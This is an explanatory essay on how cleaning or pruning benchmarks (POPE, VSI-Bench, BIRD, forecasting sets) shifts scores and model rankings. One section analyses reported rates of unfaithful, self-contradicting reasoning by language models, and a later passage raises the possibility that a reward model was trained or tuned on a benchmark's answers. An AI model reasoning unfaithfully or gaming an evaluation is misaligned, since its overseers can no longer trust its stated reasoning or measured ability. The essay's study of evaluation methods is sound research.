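Calibration compares forecasts with how often events happen, so a forecaster can score well by repeating the base rate. Paleka and colleagues give the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecast is more useful but less well calibrated, because one in five of the favourites won rather than one in ten. The Brier score, where lower is better,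 correctly ranks the second forecaster ahead, with 0.0085 against 0.0099, because every question here has the same base rate.

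## Checking what the cleaning did to the benchmark

POPE is a widely used set of yes/no questions that tests whether vision-language models report objects that are not in a photograph. It uses 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection in which annotators labelled every object belonging to 80 classes. A program generates six questions per photograph, each of the form "Is there a [object] in the image?" The gold answer is "yes" for the three questions that name an object the annotators labelled and "no" for the three that name an object they did not label.

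POPE has three versions, which differ only in how the program picks the absent objects. In the random version, it picks any three objects that aren't labeled in the photograph. In the popular version, it picks the three unlabeled objects that are most common in the collection, and in the adversarial version, it picks the three that most often appear alongside the labeled objects. Each version has 1,500 yes-items and 1,500 no-items, and the yes-items are the same in all three.

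Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, relabelled the answers for all 500 photographs. Two people agreed on "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each question.

| Original gold answer | Confirmed | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", all versions | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No", random | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| "No", popular | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| "No", adversarial | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |

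Many of the wrong "yes" answers came from similar objects, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle or parsley labelled as broccoli. Wrong "no" answers came from objects that are easy to miss, such as a person behind glass. Ambiguous cases include a teddy bear, which some annotators had counted as a bear. The popular and adversarial versions have more faulty "no" answers because the supposedly absent objects they ask about are more likely to be in the image.

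Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong answers and deleted the ambiguous items. This left an average of about 1,180 yes-items and 1,549 no-items per version, which made the labels mildly uneven, with the share of "yes" falling from 50% to 43%.

### Separating the new labels from the metric

POPE's main score is F1 for "yes", averaged over the three versions. Of the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested, InternVL2.5-26B fell from 1st place to 10th on this measure after the relabelling, while the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from 12th to 2nd. This rise may not mean that the old labels had hidden how good the larger model was.

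The published counts of right and wrong answers also give each model's balanced accuracy, which tells a different story about the larger model.

| Model | F1, POPE | F1, RePOPE | Balanced accuracy, POPE | Balanced accuracy, RePOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1% (1st) | 91.3% (10th) | 89.5% (3rd) | 92.6% (10th) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7% (12th) | 94.1% (2nd) | 89.4% (4th) | 94.7% (3rd) |
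| Ovis2-4B | 89.9% (3rd) | 94.2% (1st) | 90.3% (2nd) | 94.9% (1st) |

The 78B model ranked 4th by balanced accuracy on the original labels and moved up only one place on the new ones. On the original labels, it made about 318 mistakes per 3,000 questions and the 26B model about 315. But the 78B model answered "yes" to 44% of the questions and the 26B model to 54%. When two models make the same number of mistakes, F1 for "yes" is higher for the one that answers "yes" more often. Most of the 78B model's rise therefore comes from the metric. The 26B model's fall is mostly due to the new labels, since it drops to 10th on both measures.

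The counts for the random version show why. The relabelling changed 139 gold answers from "yes" to "no", and the 26B model's false "yes" answers rose from 60 to 111, so it must have said "yes" to at least 51 of those 139 questions. It said "yes" to at most 75 of them, because the relabelling removed only 24 of the questions previously labelled "no", and so at most 24 of the model's earlier false "yes" answers. For the 78B model, the same calculation gives between 21 and 33. Under the old answer key, both models got credit for reporting absent objects, the 26B model about twice as often.

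Rankings exaggerate small differences. On the original labels, only 0.8 points of balanced accuracy separated 3rd place from 12th. The 26B model's gap to the leader is more informative, and it grew from 1.0 to 2.4 points.

F1 scores from before and after the repair are not comparable, because always answering "yes" now scores 60.4% instead of 66.7%. Neuhaus and Hein similarly warn about accuracy, because the corrected set is no longer balanced.

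### A finding that shrank as the questions improved

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledged in the early version of their study that many of the pairs they counted as unfaithful were ambiguous. Refining the ambiguity filter lowered the unfaithfulness rates from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%.

These two ranges understate the change because they cover different models. The 13.5% rate is for GPT-4o-mini, which the early version did not test. Among models tested in both versions, the highest rate fell from 19.6% to 6.5%.

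| Model | Early version | Final version | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.6% | 6.54% | 3-fold |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.3% | 1.84% | 9-fold |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.4% | 2.09% | 6-fold |
| ChatGPT-4o | 7.0% | 0.49% | 14-fold |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.3% | 0.37% | 14-fold |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 4.9% | 0.37% | 13-fold |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short thinking budget | 3.2% | 0.04% | 80-fold |

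Ambiguity could account for the whole fall if enough of the early pairs were ambiguous. Suppose Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate on clear pairs was 1.84% all along. To produce the early rate of 16.3%, about 15% of the early pairs would have to have been ambiguous if the model contradicted itself on every ambiguous pair, or 30% if it did so on only half of them. Either share is possible for a set made with little filtering, but Arcuschin and colleagues do not report how much of the early set was ambiguous.

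Another explanation is that some of the deleted pairs were hard but clear. The early version sorted the values for each property and paired neighbours, so some comparisons were probably very close. A model that cannot determine which of two books is longer may give its usual answer to both questions. That pair would count as unfaithful even though neither question was ambiguous. The final version requires a gap of at least 5% of the property's range, which would remove many such pairs. The team also reduced the number of properties from 37 to 29, which may have made the benchmark easier or harder.

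Comparing the two versions cannot settle this, because Arcuschin and colleagues regenerated the dataset after each round instead of deleting pairs from a fixed list. A direct test would run the models on pairs that the filter rejects but a person considers clear, and could start with the 73 clear questions that the filter flagged in the team's validation. If models contradicted themselves about as often on such pairs as on the pairs the filter keeps, losing them would not have affected the result.

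In a later experiment, some of the effect remained after one known ambiguity was mostly removed. Arcuschin and colleagues made 2,650 new pairs comparing places from north to south at nearly the same longitude, or from east to west at nearly the same latitude. "South of" and "directly south of" then mean almost the same thing. GPT-4o-mini was still unfaithful on 9.06% of the pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 4.72%, while the other four models were at about 1% or below. These rates are not directly comparable with those for the full set because the new pairs are all about locations.

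### How a filter can raise a score too far

An invented example shows how much deleting clear items can matter. Suppose a set has 600 easy items, 300 hard items and 100 ambiguous ones, and a filter removes 30 easy, 90 hard and 80 ambiguous items. It flags hard items more often than easy ones, perhaps because long or unusual questions trigger it. Its precision is 40% and its recall 80%, close to the figures for Arcuschin and colleagues' filter.

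Model A scores 95% on easy items, 60% on hard ones and 50% on ambiguous ones. Model B scores 90%, 72% and 50%.

| Items scored | Number | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 1,000 | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| After filtering | 800 | 84.7% | 84.3% |
| All clear items | 900 | 83.3% | 84.0% |

The last row gives the score the builder wants. Model A scores 3.3 points below it on the original set, because of the ambiguous items, and 1.4 points above it on the filtered set, because filtering also removed almost a third of the hard items. The 20 ambiguous items that remain partly offset that loss by lowering Model A's score, which would be 85.6% without them.

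Filtering also changes the ranking of the models. Model B is better on the original set and on all the clear items, but Model A is ahead after filtering because the filter removed many of the questions on which B does better. A rise in every model's score after cleaning is therefore weak evidence that the cleaning worked, and a new ranking may be less accurate than the old one.

A builder who knows which items are hard can correct for this. Weighting each remaining hard item by 300/210 and each remaining easy item by 600/570, and leaving out the ambiguous ones, gives Model A 83.3% again. This assumes that the hard items the filter deleted resemble those it kept. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) points out that reweighting cannot make up for a fixed rule that excludes every item of some kind. For example, a rule that drops all comparisons closer than 5% leaves nothing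 from which to estimate how systems handle close comparisons.

Without difficulty labels, the builder can have people pick out the clear items in a random sample of the deleted ones, then score the models on those. In the example, three-quarters of the 120 clear items that the filter deleted are hard, so Model A would score about 69% on them and 86% on the clear items that remain, a gap large enough to be an obvious warning. The check takes little work for a set of this size, since even a sample of 100 deleted items would contain about 60 clear ones.

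### Removing more than half of a benchmark

Removing items that are easy to guess can change a benchmark even more. Brown and colleagues pruned VSI-Bench, the set of questions about videos of indoor spaces, with hand-written rules for each question type. The rules use only statistics about the answers. For example, one rule removes questions about objects whose size is close to the average for their type. The rules removed 54% of the questions, leaving 2,362 of the original 5,130 in VSI-Bench-Debiased.

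To see how the cleaning affected the benchmark, Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a model that answers questions about videos, on 10,000 questions generated from the same templates but from other scenes.

| Trained LLaVA-Video-7B | Blind | With video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 44.7 | 57.1 | 12.4 |
| VSI-Bench-Debiased | 32.0 | 48.7 | 16.7 |
| 54% removed at random (average of 10 draws) | – | – | 12.4 |

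The blind score fell by 12.7 points and the score with video by 8.4, so the gap between them widened by 4.3 points and the video now makes more difference. Deleting questions can change the gap by chance, so the last row gives a control that removes the same share at random. This left the gap unchanged, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The widening therefore depends on which questions the rules removed.

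The averages also imply that the model scored about 55.5 on the deleted questions without the video and 64.3 with it. The video therefore added almost 9 points, about half of what it added on the remaining questions, so many of the deleted questions tested vision to some extent. Brown and colleagues accepted this loss to get a set of questions whose answers are harder to guess.

The benefit depends on the model. The gap widened by 6.8 points for Cambrian-S, a model built for spatial reasoning, but by only 0.5 points for LLaVA-Video-7B without the extra training, and it narrowed slightly for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The last two already had low blind scores, so they had probably learned few of the clues that the rules removed. Testing only such models might have made the pruning seem to have no effect.

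The control can also show when pruning has no effect. Brown and colleagues removed 100 questions from MMMU, a set of image questions on academic subjects in which their test had found few learnable clues. The gap for LLaVA-OneVision-7B went from 6.7 to 7.5 points, but this small apparent improvement was within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 points produced by 1,000 random removals of the same size.

The pruning also changed what VSI-Bench covers. Some of its questions are about the direction of one object from another, at three levels of difficulty.

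| Direction questions | Original | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 217 | 5 (2.3%) | 212 |
| Medium | 378 | 324 (85.7%) | 54 |
| Hard | 373 | 257 (68.9%) | 116 |

Easy questions made up 22% of the direction questions before the pruning and 55% afterwards. If a model scores 60% on the easy ones and 30% on the others, its average would rise from 37% to 47% with no change in ability. Reporting scores separately for each type avoids this problem. A stricter control would also remove questions at random, taking as many of each type as the pruning did, so that the two pruned sets differ only in which questions of each type were removed.

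Brown and colleagues released the pruned version of VSI-Bench as a separate benchmark, not a replacement. They write that there is "no single correct pruned set". When they used a language model and a random forest to each select 200 questions for removal, the two selections shared only about 19 questions, while random selections would share about 8. They have not rerun their test on the finished set, and they note that pruning can create new patterns in the remaining answers.

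### A calibrated forecaster on a balanced set

Downsampling a forecasting set can also make a calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster answers 1,000 questions, of which 30% turn out "yes". It gives 600 of them a 10% chance of "yes", and 60 of those turn out "yes". It gives the other 400 a 60% chance, and 240 of those turn out "yes".

To get an even split, a builder keeps all 300 events that happened and a random 300 of the 700 that did not. This raises the share of events that happened from 30% to 50%, so the same forecasts no longer match how often the events occur in the dataset.

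| Forecast | Happened, original set | Happened, balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 of 600 (10%) | 60 of about 291 (21%) |
| 60% | 240 of 400 (60%) | 240 of about 309 (78%) |

On the balanced set, the forecaster seems to underestimate every probability. Another forecaster that gave 21% and 78% to the same two groups would look perfectly calibrated there, even though its predictions on the original questions would average 43.5%, while only 30% of those events happen.

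In general, if deletion keeps a share k of the events that did not happen and all of those that did, a group of events with true frequency f will appear to have the frequency

f / (f + k(1 − f)).

Here k is 300/700, or 3/7. Anyone who knows k can undo the distortion by weighting each remaining "no" by 1/k, or 7/3. Without k, a user of the balanced set cannot tell a badly calibrated forecaster from a good one. The correction also fails if the builder deleted "no" questions by some rule rather than at random, such as dropping the least interesting ones.

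Adding the negation of every question balances the labels without this side effect. A forecaster that gives an event a 10% chance of happening should give it a 90% chance of not happening, and if its forecasts for the original questions are calibrated, so are the matching forecasts for the negations. The drawback is that half of the questions are then there only to balance the labels.

### Does a filter favour the model behind it?

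If a language model decides which items to remove, the remaining items might favor or penalize that model and its relatives. The evidence is clearest for filters that delete the items a chosen model finds easy, which tend to penalize its relatives. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that models built on the same pretrained base as the filter usually fell several places in the ranking, unless they were already near the bottom. This makes sense because related models tend to be able to answer the same questions.

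*M-GATE* (2026), a grammar and translation benchmark, checks for this. It kept items that members of a panel of five models, each from a different family, had answered incorrectly. To test one family, it uses only the items that at least two of the other four models answered incorrectly, so that the family had no influence on the selection. It then compares how much that family's scores change on this subset with how much all other models' scores change. *M-GATE* advises caution when reading the grammar scores of the panel's models and related models.

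Filters that check quality rather than difficulty have less consistent effects. *AutoCodeBench* (2025) used DeepSeek models to generate programming problems and reject bad ones. The rejection step helped DeepSeek-R1, which did the checking, but it helped o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more than it helped another DeepSeek model. *AutoCodeBench* concludes that the DeepSeek family may have a slight advantage.

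Studies also disagree on whether a model has an advantage on questions it wrote. *Silencer* (2025) found that models score too well on benchmarks they generate, mostly because a model that writes a wrong gold answer tends to make the same mistake when it takes the test. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) found almost no advantage for models from the same family as the generator, and none of the four families in the study came first on its own benchmark.

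None of these studies tests an ambiguity filter. Such a filter might favour the model that runs it, because it deletes questions that model has trouble interpreting. Arcuschin and colleagues filtered their questions with ChatGPT-4o, so their results provide a rough check. Between the two versions of their study, the unfaithfulness rate fell 14-fold both for ChatGPT-4o and for DeepSeek R1, which comes from a different company. This gives no sign that the filter favoured ChatGPT-4o, but the questions also changed in several other ways, and the two versions used different releases of ChatGPT-4o. A proper test would filter the same pool of questions separately with several models and compare the rankings on the resulting sets.

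### When rankings survive correction

Whether systems keep their order after a correction depends less on how many gold answers were wrong than on whether some systems agreed with the wrong answers more than others did. Suppose a share e of the items in a yes/no set have the wrong key, and a system matches the wrong answer on a share m of these. It earns em from them before the correction and e(1 − m) afterwards, so its score changes by

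e(1 − 2m).

If m is the same for every system, all the scores move together and the ranking doesn't change, however large e is. But m varied between systems on the wrong "yes" answers in POPE's random version. InternVL2.5-26B matched between 37% and 54% of them, and InternVL2.5-78B matched between 15% and 24%.

An audit of seven existing benchmarks found an even larger difference. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) ran 114 models on benchmarks that ask for the best of several responses or the right option in a multiple-choice question. They flagged items on which stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to disagree with the gold answer. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled according to GPT-5.4, which weighed the judgments of several strong models. On the benchmarks that compare responses, one reward model (a model trained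 to rate responses) agreed with 78% of the wrong gold answers they detected, while similar models agreed with 38%.

If 5% of the items in a two-option set were wrong in this way, correcting them would lower that model's score by 2.8 points and raise the others' by 1.2. Land and Bikel suggest that the model may have trained on the benchmark's answers or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but it is not possible to tell which from the responses alone.

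A test set with many wrong labels can still give a stable ranking. ImageNet-Hard is a collection of photographs that an earlier classifier could not identify, and according to Guo, 32% of those taken from the original ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. When Guo rescored models on these photographs using classes that human annotators had found in them, the best model's accuracy changed by only 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 2.2. No model in the top ten moved by more than two places. Wrong labels in image classification may hurt all strong models about equally, because with a thousand classes, a model is unlikely to match a wrong label by chance.

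The results are less reassuring for BIRD, a benchmark in which systems turn questions into database queries. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) checked 200 random items by hand and found that 68 had faulty gold queries, ambiguous questions or inconsistent data. Their automated audit puts the error rate for the whole development set at about 37%. They estimate that, at this error rate, a difference between two systems is reliable only if it exceeds 5.09 points, but the leading systems are 1 to 3 points apart. They could not reliably distinguish the top system from the next 20.

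Zhou and colleagues detect errors but do not correct them or rescore the systems, so their results don't show whether the top system would lose its place. They cite another audit in which corrections moved systems by up to nine places. The database and photograph tasks are too different to compare their results directly, but both sets of results suggest rescoring systems on corrected answers to see how the rankings change, because the error rate alone does not predict this.

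A second round of checking may also be necessary. The BIRD team released a revised development set in November 2025 after an expert review, but it still contained 47 of the 68 errors that Zhou and colleagues had found.

### What to publish with a cleaned set

Most of the doubts above come from missing records rather than bad methods. A builder can prevent these doubts by publishing the following with the cleaned set.

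- **The deleted and corrected items.** Each should have its original gold answer, the rule or model that flagged it, and any new answer. Others can then check whether the deleted items were really ambiguous or just hard, as they cannot do with Arcuschin and colleagues' early pairs.
- **Counts by gold answer and question type, before and after.** These would show that POPE went from 50% to 43% "yes", or that VSI-Bench lost most of its medium direction questions. For forecasting questions, the share of "no" items kept is also needed to correct calibration.
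- **Scores on both sets, for the same models.** Guo recommends reporting accuracy on corrected labels next to the original figure. Accuracy on yes-items and no-items separately lets readers work out whether a change comes from the labels or the metric.
- **A random-removal control.** The builder should delete the same number of items at random, ideally within each question type, and repeat this many times. The spread of the resulting scores shows how much of a change could be due to chance.
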